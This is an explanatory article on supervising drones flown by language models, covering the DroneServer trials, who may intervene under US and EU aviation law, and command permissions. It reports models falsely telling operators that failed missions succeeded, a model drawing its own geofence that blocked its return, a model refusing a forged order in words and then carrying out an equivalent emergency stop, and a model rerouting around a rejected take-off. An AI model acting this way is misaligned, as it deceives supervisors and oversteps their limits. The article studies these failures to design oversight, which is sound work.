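# Supervising drones flown by language models: who can intervene, and how

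## What a language model does when it flies a drone, and what is left to the supervisor

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Usually a person flies it by radio or loads a route beforehand for the onboard software to follow. In the last few years, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn instructions in ordinary words into something the aircraft's software can carry out. A model that chooses and issues the flight commands, such as take off, go to a point or land, is an *LLM pilot*. The person who watches one or more such aircraft, and who may correct, stop or take over from the model, is the *supervisor*.

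The supervisor's work depends on how much of the flying the language model does, which is less than the phrase "flies a drone" suggests.

### One command, from the sentence to the motors

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) gave language models almost exactly the order "fly 60 metres north and land", adding a height of 20 metres and a request to confirm arrival. Their system, DroneServer, comes from the University of California, Irvine, and its layers are typical enough to serve as the example here.

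The operator types the order into a host application, an ordinary computer program. The host sends it to the model, usually in a company's data centre, with a description of every function the model may call. DroneServer offers 98 of them. The model has no connection to the aircraft and can only reply with text and requests to call functions, for instance a take-off to 20 metres. The host passes each request to DroneServer, which checks it against limits such as height, speed and location. DroneServer then rejects the request and returns a reason, or translates it into MAVLink, the messaging standard of the main open-source drone systems. The message goes over the network to the aircraft's *autopilot*, the firmware that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands. The autopilot works out how fast each motor has to turn, and the speed controllers drive the motors at those speeds.

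The result then returns to the model, which decides what to ask for next. The model can go wrong here if it takes a reply that the aircraft has accepted a command to mean that the aircraft has finished carrying it out. Ramos Silva and Burke gave their system a separate function for waiting and monitoring. Without one, they explain, a model orders the take-off and the flight to the target in immediate succession, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height. For the 60-metre flight, a careful model therefore orders the take-off, checks the height until it is right, sends the target's coordinates, checks the position until it matches, and only then orders the landing. It makes these checks using *telemetry*, which is the position, speed, battery level and status that the aircraft reports. The model's later account of the flight to the operator is a *self-report*, which can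 differ from the telemetry.

The layers work at very different speeds. The autopilot's loops that hold the aircraft level run hundreds of times a second, while the model needs seconds to make a decision. Across the eleven models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested most fully, the median time for one decision ran from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds, and small models on a laptop took 14.5 to 35.3 seconds. Sending a command to the server and getting the answer back added 0.17 to 0.5 seconds, and the safety checks added about a tenth of a millisecond. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar times for ten models steering by camera image, 0.6 to 3.5 seconds per step.

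A quadcopter, the common drone with four rotors, has no stability of its own. If a language model took three seconds to produce each command and nothing else controlled the rotors, the drone would tumble long before the next command. An autopilot that corrects 200 times a second makes 600 corrections in that time. So the model commands the flight and the autopilot stabilises it. At landing, on every real flight that Ramos Silva and Burke could check against the aircraft's own recorder, the autopilot had shut the motors down 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command to do so arrived.

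If the model stalls or the network drops, the autopilot keeps the aircraft airborne and level, and a *failsafe*, a fixed reaction to a fault, makes it wait in the air or return to its launch point. But the autopilot flies just as steadily to the wrong place as to the right one, so the supervisor has to watch the model's decisions and cannot judge them by how smoothly the aircraft flies.

### Writing the plan, flying the steps, directing other agents

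Systems differ in how long the model stays involved. In the simplest arrangement, it writes a plan once, as a program, a mission file or a list of places, and has no further part in controlling the drone. Twelve of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke examined worked this way. Some designers choose this arrangement out of caution. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a small model only turns transcribed speech into a structured record, and conventional planning software, which always gives the same output for the same input, does the rest. A supervisor can read such a plan before take-off and know that the model won't change it in flight, but the model also can't respond to anything that happens.

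A model that pilots step by step can respond to events during the flight. In *AerialClaw* (2026), an open-source framework, the model picks one skill and sees the result before picking the next, while the surrounding software validates each choice before execution. DroneServer works in the same way, as does the test of Park and colleagues, where the model has just four actions: go towards a point in the image, rotate, think, and declare that it has finished. Nobody can read the whole flight in advance, because the model has not yet decided most of it. The supervisor has to follow the decisions as they come or rely on limits that hold whatever the model decides.

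A model can also direct other agents that each fly a drone. Park and colleagues tried this with four simulated drones. In one set-up, a single model saw all four camera views and returned four actions at once. In the other, it acted as commander and wrote a short order for each drone ("go to the sign at the far left and read it"), and a second model on each drone flew it. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 50% of the missions when it flew all four drones itself and 93.3% as commander. Speed was part of the reason. When one of the larger models produced all four actions, a step took about seven seconds and the fleet moved about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times when each drone had its own model.

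The pilots under the commander were always copies of one capable model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so a weak commander gained partly from having pilots that were more capable than itself. The clearest test is Gemini Robotics-ER 2 commanding copies of itself, which raised its success rate from 53.3% to 76.7%. Each figure comes from 30 missions, so the result supports an advantage for splitting the work between a commander and pilots, but the size of that advantage remains uncertain.

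*AeroWeaver* (2026) assigns one local agent to each aircraft, and the agents coordinate as peers. Other designs divide the work by task. In *Chat with UAV*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use one agent to plan and another to turn the plan into commands, because a single model that did both tended to mix code into its plans. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026), a coordinator passes requests to agents with specialised jobs, such as spatial calculation or moving the swarm. All these designs complicate the supervisor's job, because an agent that makes an odd move may have correctly followed a mistaken order from another model.

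### A scale from parser to autopilot

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's growing role into five levels. At each level, the model takes over a job that separate software did before.

| Level | Role of the model | What the model produces | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parser | Start, destination and places to visit, extracted from the instruction | Route planner, path planner, control platform, safety pilot |
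| 2 | Route planner | An ordered list of places | Path planner, control platform, safety pilot |
| 3 | Path planner | Detailed waypoints, with heights | Control platform, safety pilot |
| 4 | Executor | The complete trajectory, with take-off, landing and mission patterns, and remote control of the flight | Safety pilot |
| 5 | Autopilot | Actions, with explanations that let a person intervene | No routine human part; the model can ask for help |

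The name of the top level, Level 5, is easy to confuse with the autopilot described above. Yuan and colleagues state that the model at this level makes the decisions of a qualified human pilot but still carries them out through other software, rather than moving the control surfaces itself.

Yuan and colleagues' own system is at Level 1. When a pilot asks to check the forests within 5 kilometres of Purdue University, the model extracts the place, the target and the distance, and ordinary algorithms plan the flight. If the pilot mentions something outside the categories the model looks for, such as that the cargo is urgent medicine, the route does not change. They stopped at Level 1 because they judged the general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4o, not capable enough for a higher level.

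A year later that judgement looks too cautious for short, simple flights. Ramos Silva and Burke place DroneServer at Level 4 because the model issues the flight commands to a real aircraft while a human safety pilot stands by. This fairly describes who does what. But Yuan and colleagues also expect a Level 4 model to know the traffic patterns of different aircraft and plan for unfamiliar missions, as well as know the airspace rules required from Level 3. Short flights with small quadcopters hardly test these abilities. A system can therefore be placed at a high level because of the authority it gives the model, even if it has not shown the competence that the level assumes.

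Practitioners are more cautious than the research prototypes suggest. Chen, Que and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, surveyed 52 practitioners in 15 countries. They found that 82.7% preferred a hybrid mode, with the model assisting on board, to direct control by the model, and that the average maturity rating for every task was below three out of five. The sample is small and models have improved since, but the survey suggests that a supervisor today is as likely to encounter a Level 1 system as a model with full command.

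### The DroneServer trials

Much of the quantitative evidence on supervising an LLM pilot comes from the DroneServer study, for which Ramos Silva and Burke wrote ten missions in plain English. They range from a take-off, short hover and landing to a survey of more than ten minutes. Two are safety tests. One is an order to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted area. The other is a demand, backed by a forged authorisation, that the model cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs.

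In each trial, one model received one mission and then flew without any further message from a person. Ramos Silva and Burke judged the outcome from telemetry and the server's log, never from the model's own account. The main part of the study was 863 simulated trials with eleven models from four companies. Each model attempted eight of the missions five times on each of two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. Smaller campaigns added other models, the remaining missions and 27 trials on real quadcopters. During every real flight, a *safety pilot* stood by with a direct radio link to the aircraft. A safety pilot's only task is to take over the aircraft or stop it.

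Of the 1,037 trials that Ramos Silva and Burke scored, 914 (88%) passed and 123 failed. They call these figures a census and warn against treating them as a success rate, because the totals combine very different campaigns. The totals also count a trial with the 50-kilometre order as passed whenever the aircraft stayed safe, whether the model declined or the server blocked the command. If only blocked attempts count as passes in those trials, the failures rise to 172.

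On the six ordinary missions of the core, leaving out the safety tests, each model completed between 75.9% and 100% of its trials on ArduPilot, and eight of the eleven models reached at least 90%. On PX4 the range was 60% to 100%, and seven models reached at least 90%. The models did worse on longer and more complicated tasks. They found the nearest hospital through a map service, flew there and came back in 37 of 51 trials. When a model had to supervise the long survey itself, only three of nine trials passed.

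On the real aircraft, 25 of the 27 trials passed. In the other two, the model itself aborted, once after the server rejected an infeasible target and once after the aircraft's state changed between two of the model's decisions.

These figures come from small samples. By the statistical interval the study uses, even a perfect score on one autopilot, 30 passes in 30 trials over the six missions, is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. For a single mission, five passes in five are compatible with a rate as low as 57%. The real flights took place in netted cages, the larger 20 feet across, and no real drone in the study flew the 60 metres north. On the main flight day, the ceiling was 3 metres and the speed limit was 2 metres a second.

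Ramos Silva and Burke also built the server, wrote the missions and scored the results, and no outside party has replicated the work. After flights had begun, they changed four test settings in ways that made passes more likely, although by their own calculation this raised the headline figure only slightly. Faults in the server, rather than in the models, caused many of the failures, which lowered the pass rate. The results therefore apply to one combination of models, server and missions. They are good evidence that current models can usually fly short, well-specified tasks through such an interface, but weak evidence about how the models would handle a delivery over a town in gusty wind.

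### Supervising, and what counts as unexpected

In *supervisory control*, a person sets the goals, watches and intervenes, while an automatic system handles the continuous control. When an LLM flies the drone, it also makes some of the decisions about how to turn the goal into motor commands, so the person's role has to be defined more carefully.

A person is *in the loop* if an act cannot happen until they approve it, and *on the loop* if it goes ahead unless they stop it. One system can use both. In Yuan and colleagues' set-up, the human pilot is in the loop because they accept the flight plan, then the route and then the path before anything goes to the aircraft. Once the aircraft is flying, a person on the loop watches a monitor and can make corrections. In the real DroneServer flights, the safety pilot was on the loop throughout. Stepping in means issuing an *override*, a command from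 a person or software that takes precedence over the LLM pilot's commands.

Descriptions of systems often do not make the difference clear. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) presents a model that coordinates a whole swarm from take-off to the end of the mission without human-in-the-loop intervention during execution. That phrase rules out approval of each step, but leaves unclear whether somebody can still stop the swarm, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. The two terms also do not specify who has the legal authority to intervene, or whether the person's role amounts to meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how far people must stay in control of important outcomes.

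The supervisor steps in when the model does something unexpected, and that word covers four different things.

The model may take a wrong action while pursuing the right goal. In the largest group of failures in the DroneServer study (20 trials), the model moved on to the next command without checking that the aircraft had reached the point it was sent to.

The model may refuse to act, or fail to. A refusal can be right, as it was in 48 of the 110 core trials with the 50-kilometre order, when the model declined and sent no command. A refusal can also rest on bad information, and Ramos Silva and Burke found that a faulty battery reading from their own server had influenced some refusals. Failures to act are harder to spot because the model does not report them. In tests by Park and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to its target in 63.1% of its runs but succeeded in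 only 21.2%, since it often did not declare that it had arrived. If a model stops making decisions, the aircraft may hover stably while its battery drains.

A language model may do something nobody asked for. On the hospital mission, the model GLM-4.7-Flash reached its destination and then drew a new *geofence*, a software boundary that the aircraft may not cross, around the destination. The server enforced the new boundary and refused every command that would have brought the drone home. The best-known story of this kind, in which a US Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation, spread in 2023 but was a thought experiment, according to the later official account.

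Finally, the model may give a false report. In about half of the failed DroneServer trials, models told the operator that the mission had succeeded. The aircraft may be doing nothing alarming at that moment, and a supervisor who relies on the model's messages has no reason to check the aircraft.

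## Deciding who may intervene

Several people and organisations can stop or redirect a drone flown by a language model, but few have everything they need to do it well. They need legal authority from aviation law, an employer or the person responsible for the flight. They also need a link or control that reaches the aircraft in time, and enough knowledge of the flight to choose the right command.

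The *remote pilot in command* in the table below is the person legally responsible for a flight. This person is often, but not always, the supervisor.

| Who or what | Authority | Technical means | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot in command | Final authority over the flight | Depends on the control station; at worst only a chat window to the model | Usually the fullest picture of one flight |
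| Safety pilot | Whatever the remote pilot in command or the operator delegates | Direct radio link to one aircraft | Sees the aircraft, may not know the model's plan |
| Supervisor of several aircraft | Final if also remote pilot in command, otherwise delegated | Control software for the whole fleet | Divides attention between aircraft |
| Operations manager | Can cancel flights on the operator's behalf | Usually a telephone | Staff, schedules and weather, rarely the live flight |
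| Air traffic authority | Can refuse or withdraw access to controlled airspace | Voice contact with the operator, no link to the aircraft | Other traffic, often not the small drone itself |
| Company that serves the model | None over the flight | Can refuse requests, change the model or withdraw it | The messages that the host application sends |
| Automatic monitor | None of its own; it enforces limits that people set | Can block or replace commands within milliseconds | Only what its sensors and settings supply |

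A remote pilot in command can have full authority over a drone but no way to use it except through the model. If the only control on the screen is a chat window, an order to turn back goes to the model, which may take seconds to answer, misread the order or decline it. The operations manager has to reach the pilot by telephone first.

One person may also have the knowledge needed to intervene while another has the means. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the pilot who plans the flight with the model and the safety pilot who watches the monitor may be different people. The safety pilot can then see that an aircraft has turned west, but only the pilot who planned the flight knows whether the plan called for it, so the two must be able to talk to each other.

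An operator may choose to let some people monitor a mission without being able to intervene. Ramos Silva and Burke designed DroneServer so that a user with read-only permission can follow a mission's status and history but cannot command the aircraft. This suits a client or an operations manager, who may have good reason to follow the mission but no need to control the drone.

Automatic monitors react faster than any person, but a wrong setting can make them useless. DroneServer orders the aircraft home when the battery falls to 25% and orders it to land at 10%, without input from the model. The software library that supplies the battery reading is documented as returning a fraction between 0 and 1. Ramos Silva and Burke found that on one version of ArduPilot it instead returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%. A monitor set to act at 0.25 would then not act until the battery was at 0.25%. They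 corrected the conversion, but an operator who had only read the documentation would have thought the monitor worked.

Some people can intervene in a flight without knowing it. Ramos Silva and Burke capped the number of model decisions and function calls in each trial, as well as its duration and cost. In ten trials, one of these limits cut the model off while the aircraft was still in the air. The person who sets a company's monthly spending cap on the model could do the same without knowing about the flight.

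### The remote pilot in US law

In the United States, most commercial flights with drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) come under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. Each flight needs a remote pilot in command with an FAA certificate. Under section 107.19, this person is directly responsible for the flight, has final authority over it and must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. A language model cannot take this role, because only a person can hold the certificate.

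Section 107.35 forbids anyone to act as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit for a particular operator. It can also waive the rule that, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, otherwise requires a pilot or a network of observers to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight. Section 107.19, which requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone, is not on the list of rules the FAA can waive, so an operator with permission to assign four drones to one pilot still needs a pilot who can direct each of the four.

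The FAA's guidance on Part 107, Advisory Circular 107-2A, allows a pilot to command a drone through automation as well as manual control, provided that the pilot can change the route or height or order an immediate landing. The FAA had pre-programmed flight plans in mind, but typing "land now" to an LLM flying the drone is arguably also a command through automation. Because the model can misinterpret or refuse the order, a button that sends the landing command straight to the autopilot meets the requirement far more convincingly.

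In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different arrangement, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions in its section on certificated operators. The *operations supervisor* is responsible for overall safety and security, compliance with the rules, and staff training. *Flight coordinators* directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if safety requires it. Despite the titles, the operations supervisor is closer to the operations manager in the table, and the flight coordinator watches the aircraft. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Mondaq's *FAA proposes new rule to normalize beyond visual line of sight operations* contrasts this with Part 107 and places overall responsibility on the operations supervisor. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) traces that duty to section 108.305 of the proposal.

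Part 107 gives one person the final authority and requires that person to be able to direct the aircraft. The proposal splits these responsibilities between two roles. The operations supervisor has overall responsibility but need not be watching any flight, while the flight coordinator has to intervene but may have only a limited set of controls.

Drone companies and their associations objected to those limited controls. They warned that flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the aircraft directly, which in effect rules out the traditional pilot (DLA Piper, 2025). One counter-proposal, in DroneXL's *FAA forgot drone pilot in Part 108* (2025), would add a separate pathway for low-risk flights. A certificated remote pilot in command would remain responsible for the flight and would either steer with a standard controller or use a simple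 pre-programmed route.

The objection is stronger when a language model flies the drone, because a high-level command may have to pass through the model that has failed. If the "return home" button sends its command directly to the autopilot, the flight coordinator can intervene even without a joystick. When the aircraft is several kilometres away, using the button may also be safer than steering by hand over a delayed video link. An operator should therefore find out which component receives the coordinator's command, and whether that component still works when the model fails.

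Other parts of the proposal affect who may control the drones. Operators would record the names of the staff assigned to each flight. The Transportation Security Administration would require security checks, possibly including fingerprints and a criminal record search, for operations supervisors and flight coordinators. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. It would also approve *automated data service providers*, companies that help keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. Information from these companies can also redirect a flight.

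None of this is in force. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final rule had been under federal regulatory review since 10 July and was legally due by 7 December. The rule's contents were not public when the FAA submitted it, according to Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, so nobody outside government could tell whether the intervention duties had survived. The FAA had reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026, but only on right of way and the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position. Without a final rule, an operator planning flights at the start of December 2026 had to work under Part 107 and its waivers.

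### When a flight counts as autonomous in Europe

In the EU, Regulation 2019/947 defines an *autonomous operation* as one in which the aircraft flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. The definition does not consider how sophisticated the software is, so a drone whose language model chooses every turn is not autonomous if a remote pilot can intervene throughout the flight. Even a drone that follows a fixed route with no AI is autonomous if nobody can intervene.

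The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, defines the remote pilot of an automatically flown unmanned aircraft as the natural person who monitors its course and remains able to intervene and change that course at any time. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds that a lost radio link or an emergency procedure does not by itself make a flight autonomous, because the definition of autonomous flight concerns flights planned to be autonomous.

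The permission the operator needs depends on the classification. Low-risk flights in the *open category* need no prior authorisation, but the remote pilot must be able to control the aircraft except when the link fails. EASA does not accept autonomous flights in this category. Autonomous flights can take place in the *specific category*, where the operator assesses the risks and usually needs an authorisation from the national authority, or in the *certified category*, which covers the highest risks. In the specific category, the operator normally designates a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, it must instead allocate the pilot's duties for every phase, including responsibility for ending a flight that endangers a crewed aircraft.

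An operator without a real means of intervention needs more demanding approval. This gives operators a strong reason to keep one, but also tempts them to claim one that would not work in practice. The definition of an autonomous operation contains no time limit and does not mention language models. A supervisor who can only ask the model to change course has a weak claim to be able to intervene "at any time", because the model may be busy, wrong or disconnected when the supervisor needs it. An authority examining the case can reasonably ask the operator to demonstrate the intervention with the model switched off.

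The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sorts AI systems by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it makes some decisions and acts on them, while the person directs or supervises it and can override it. At the lower tier of Level 3, the person has only limited authority and intervenes when the system raises an alert, and at the higher tier nobody supervises it. The paper's detailed guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation, NPA 2025-07, on turning its work on trustworthy AI into formal specifications.

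An LLM pilot with one attentive supervisor on the loop fits Level 2 fairly well. If the same person supervises four aircraft and looks at each only when an alarm sounds, the arrangement looks more like Level 3, for which that guidance offers no detailed method. An operator can move from one level to the other by adding drones, without changing the model's software.

### How far the AI Act reaches

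Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

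But Article 14 does not apply directly to flying a drone. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI systems in the products listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, and that list includes unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it makes future aviation rules for AI safety components. Aviation law will therefore impose the duty to provide a stop button on drone makers, in whatever form the Commission and EASA give it.

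The Act can still apply to another system on the drone. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk regardless of the product they run on, such as certain kinds of remote biometric identification. If an inspection drone also identified people by their faces, Article 14 could cover the identification system but not the model that steers the aircraft. The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

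The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2019/947 in its own law after leaving the EU, but the AI Act does not apply there. British police can also intervene, though the table omits them. Under a 2021 law, an officer with reasonable grounds can require the person controlling a drone to land it. The officer has no link to the aircraft, so has to find the person who has one. When the controls are in another town and a model issues the commands, the operator needs to make that person easy to identify and reach.

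The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flights, likewise treats an aircraft as autonomous if a pilot cannot intervene in the management of the flight. It left such aircraft out of its framework for remotely piloted aircraft. A national authority's permission for autonomous flight should not be expected to be valid in another country.

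### The company that serves the model

None of these aviation rules gives a role to the company that runs a cloud-hosted model. The company is neither the operator nor the remote pilot. But an LLM pilot that flies step by step needs an answer from the company's computers for every decision, and the company can refuse the request, change the model or withdraw it.

Ramos Silva and Burke reached some models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whichever company hosts the chosen model. On 8 August 2026, before any flying began, OpenRouter rejected all nine of their requests for DeepSeek v4-pro with an error about data policy. Six days later they reached the same model through OpenRouter, and it flew a real drone. Their software had required one particular host for the rejected requests, but later let OpenRouter choose. They report this difference but do not claim it as the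 cause, because they never repeated the rejected requests. A supervisor in that position would have lost the model flying the drone without knowing why.

The service in between had refused the request, not the model, and a supervisor needs to be able to tell which one refused. A model that declines an order may have detected a danger, so the supervisor should look at the aircraft, whereas a rejection from the service contains no information about the flight.

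Access to a whole account can fail, as well as a single request. One provider locked the researchers out of their account, which prevented five planned repeat flights. The lockout only delayed a study, but if an operator ran all its aircraft through one account, the same event would leave every aircraft without a pilot at once.

A change of model is harder to notice than a refusal. Two of the eleven main models in the DroneServer study were preview versions, which the provider may revise or withdraw. OpenRouter also chooses which company runs a model and at what numerical precision. Lower precision saves memory but can alter a model's answers, so a model may control the drone differently even if its name hasn't changed. Tests from March are weak evidence of how a model will behave in June unless the operator has fixed the version, the host and the settings.

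During the study, Google withdrew a generally available Pro model, and Ramos Silva and Burke used a preview version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its place. A withdrawal like this makes a study harder to repeat, and it leaves an operator either flying with a replacement that has not passed the operator's own tests or not flying until it has.

None of these powers is a stop control. In one simulated survey, Ramos Silva and Burke destroyed the program that had started the mission. The autopilot already held the route, so the drone flew on and reached four more points of its plan during the 243 seconds when nothing was connected to the server. If the model had been sending one command at a time, the drone would have finished the last one and waited. The effect of losing the model therefore depends on how the operator uses it, and the provider cannot tell which effect it is causing. The provider can see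 the content of the prompts and the telemetry that the host sends, and so can the routing service if the operator uses one.

A locally hosted model removes much of this outside power. Nobody else can withdraw a file on the operator's own disk, and Ramos Silva and Burke recommend including at least one such model in any set of tests meant to be repeated. But on the laptop they used, the two local models that ran the full set of missions failed the same six multi-step missions, though both managed the basic flight and kept the aircraft inside its boundary when given the 50-kilometre order. Stronger hardware could run larger models, so this result does not settle the choice for a company with its own servers.

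An operator that stays with a cloud model can at least reduce surprises by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, asking for a contract that requires notice of model changes, and repeating its acceptance tests after every change. It can also keep a second tested model from another company for later flights. Switching models in mid-air is a poor idea because the new model would have to reconstruct what the first one was doing. The plan for the current flight should be for the drone to hold position and hand over to a person.

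### An authority table for one supervisor and four drones

Suppose a US company inspects a solar farm with four small quadcopters, each flown by its own cloud-hosted LLM. The supervisor holds an FAA certificate and is remote pilot in command of all four, under a waiver of the one-aircraft limit. A deputy with the same certificate is at a second control station on the site. The operations manager is in an office 200 kilometres away. The LLMs' commands pass through a safety server that the company runs. The supervisor and deputy also each have a direct link to every autopilot that bypasses both the LLMs and the server.

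| Who or what | May do | May not do | Reaches the aircraft by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Give any lawful order; release an aircraft from a hold | Widen a safety limit in flight without the deputy's agreement, except in an emergency | Control software and direct link |
| Deputy | Order any aircraft to hold, return or land; take command when the supervisor hands over or is unreachable | Assign new tasks before taking command | Second control station and direct link |
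| Operations manager | Cancel a flight or the whole day's work | Order a flight to start or continue | Telephone to supervisor or deputy |
| Air traffic control | Refuse or withdraw permission for controlled airspace | Command the aircraft directly | Telephone to supervisor or deputy |
| Safety server | Refuse commands outside the limits; order a return or landing when the battery is low | Change its own limits | Automatic commands to the autopilot |
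| LLM pilot | Carry out the assigned inspection | Cancel a person's order, end a hold or change a limit | Requests to the safety server |
| Model provider | Nothing in flight | Give any flight instruction | No link; if its service fails, the aircraft holds |

Under the Part 108 proposal, the operations manager's role would roughly match that of the proposal's operations supervisor, while the supervisor and deputy would both be flight coordinators. Because those two would share a title, someone would have to decide which of them has final authority.

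The company also needs an order of precedence for commands that conflict:

1. A takeover by the supervisor or deputy on the direct link.
2. The safety server's limits and low-battery actions.
3. An order to hold, return or land from the supervisor or deputy through the ordinary software.
4. Any other order from whoever is remote pilot in command.
5. A command from the LLM pilot.

The direct link ranks above the server because a limit can itself be dangerous, as when GLM-4.7-Flash's own geofence blocked its way home. A person must be able to override such a mistake. US law supports this ranking, since Part 107 allows the remote pilot in command to deviate from the rules as far as an emergency requires. The geofence case also explains why the table forbids the model to change a limit. A model that could do so could raise its own commands from fifth place to second.

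Suppose the supervisor tells drone 2 to continue along a row of panels, but the deputy orders it to hold because a maintenance crane has started to move. The drone holds, even though the supervisor is senior. An order to stop moving takes effect at once from either person, and only the supervisor can release it, after speaking to the deputy. A needless hold uses a minute of battery, whereas continuing by mistake could fly the drone into the crane. Similarly, when its telemetry is missing or out of date, DroneServer still accepts orders to land, return, hold or make an emergency stop, but rejects orders to take off or begin a new movement.

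Two stop orders can also conflict. If the supervisor orders a return and the deputy orders a hold, the aircraft holds first, because it can return later but cannot undo a flight through the crane's path. The supervisor then decides. If the battery drains to the set level during the hold, the server's low-battery action overrides it. Cutting the motors makes the aircraft fall, so the company should reserve that order for a person who can see what is underneath.

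If the operations manager calls while the supervisor is bringing the aircraft home and says the client needs the last row today, the supervisor's order stands. The manager can shorten the work but can't extend it. This follows from the remote pilot's final authority under section 107.19, but the company should still write it down, because an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer over the phone.

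The software has to enforce the same ranking, because two control stations won't automatically follow what people have agreed. In simulation, Ramos Silva and Burke found that ArduPilot accepted connections from several control programs, while PX4 stayed with the first one that connected. With ArduPilot, a later command may therefore replace an earlier one regardless of who sent it, and with PX4 the deputy's station might not reach the aircraft at all. ICAO's guidance for remotely piloted aircraft avoids the problem by giving control to only one station at a time, with a defined handover between stations. The company can do the same for ordinary commands but accept the deputy's hold, return and land commands at any time. Each person and each model also needs a separate login, so that the server can apply the ranking and the log shows who sent each command.

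An autopilot's failsafe reacts to a lost radio link, but the link still works when a supervisor faints or leaves the room, so that case needs its own trigger. The company might have the control software ask the supervisor for a response at set intervals. If none comes, the software alerts the deputy and puts all four aircraft on hold. The deputy becomes remote pilot in command, a change Part 107 permits during flight. The written procedure has to name the deputy in advance, and the FAA's waiver has to cover the deputy for four aircraft too. The deputy then brings the drones home one at a time.

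If the deputy does not answer either, the server orders the aircraft home at different heights so that their paths do not cross. If the server has also failed, each autopilot follows its own failsafe. The LLM pilot never inherits the supervisor's authority, even if it is the only participant still responding and offers to finish the inspection.

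## Deciding what the model may do without asking

The authority table for the solar farm allows the LLM pilot to carry out the assigned inspection, but it doesn't specify whether the model may take off, cross a road or land in a field without asking. The operator has to decide this for each kind of command before the flight, because a supervisor has little time to decide once the aircraft is in the air.

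### Four kinds of permission

An operator can forbid the model from using a command, require a person's approval for it, allow it unless a person vetoes it, or allow it freely. The difference matters most when the supervisor doesn't respond, perhaps because they are watching another drone.

| Permission | If the supervisor does not respond | Suits commands that |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Nothing happens, and the model cannot ask | Could do irreversible harm and are never part of the model's task |
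| Approval | Nothing happens | Add risk and can wait |
| Veto | The command goes ahead after a set time | Are easy to reverse but worth a look |
| Free | The command goes ahead at once | Reduce risk, or fall within a plan that a person has approved |

Whether the model may carry out a command without asking depends on how easily somebody can undo the command, how much energy it adds, who is underneath and how much time there is. A drone can turn back after a wrong turn, but nobody can recall it once it is falling. Height, speed and spinning rotors all carry energy that can hurt someone, so a take-off deserves more caution than a landing. Every command is riskier with people below, even a correct one, because a motor can still fail. Time pressure is often a reason to let the model act without asking. For example, when the battery is nearly empty, waiting for approval is more dangerous than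 acting without it.

Whether a command needs approval must depend on what it does to the aircraft, not on its name. DroneServer originally required confirmation before the function that cuts the motors, but not before an emergency-stop mode with the same effect. In one simulated trial, GPT-5.2 refused every part of the forged order in words and then called that emergency stop. Ramos Silva and Burke have since closed this gap. On a real quadcopter that was already armed and at low height, a model's take-off request was rejected, so the model climbed by requesting a relative move instead. This was a sensible recovery, but an operator who wants to approve every climb would have to require approval for both commands.

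### Approval, veto and the cost of asking

Merlin Labs, a US start-up, is testing a system that flies a Cessna Caravan, a small propeller aeroplane, with a test pilot on board. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a flight in which a language-processing model listened to a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to a new course.

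Approval works well in that cockpit because one pilot with free hands watches one aircraft, can compare the turn with the controller's instruction, and loses little if the turn starts two seconds late. Approving each turn will be harder without a crew. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*, reports a planned demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco. With nobody in the cockpit, a person must either approve each turn over a data link, which can fail, or approve a set of turns before departure.

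Human-factors researchers call approval *management by consent* and veto *management by exception*. A veto spares the supervisor from answering every request, but it protects people only if the supervisor notices the announcement and the objection gets through. If the link drops during the countdown, silence could mean either consent or a lost objection. The aircraft should therefore carry out a command subject to veto only while the link is working, and otherwise hold. The length of the countdown depends on the supervisor's reaction time.

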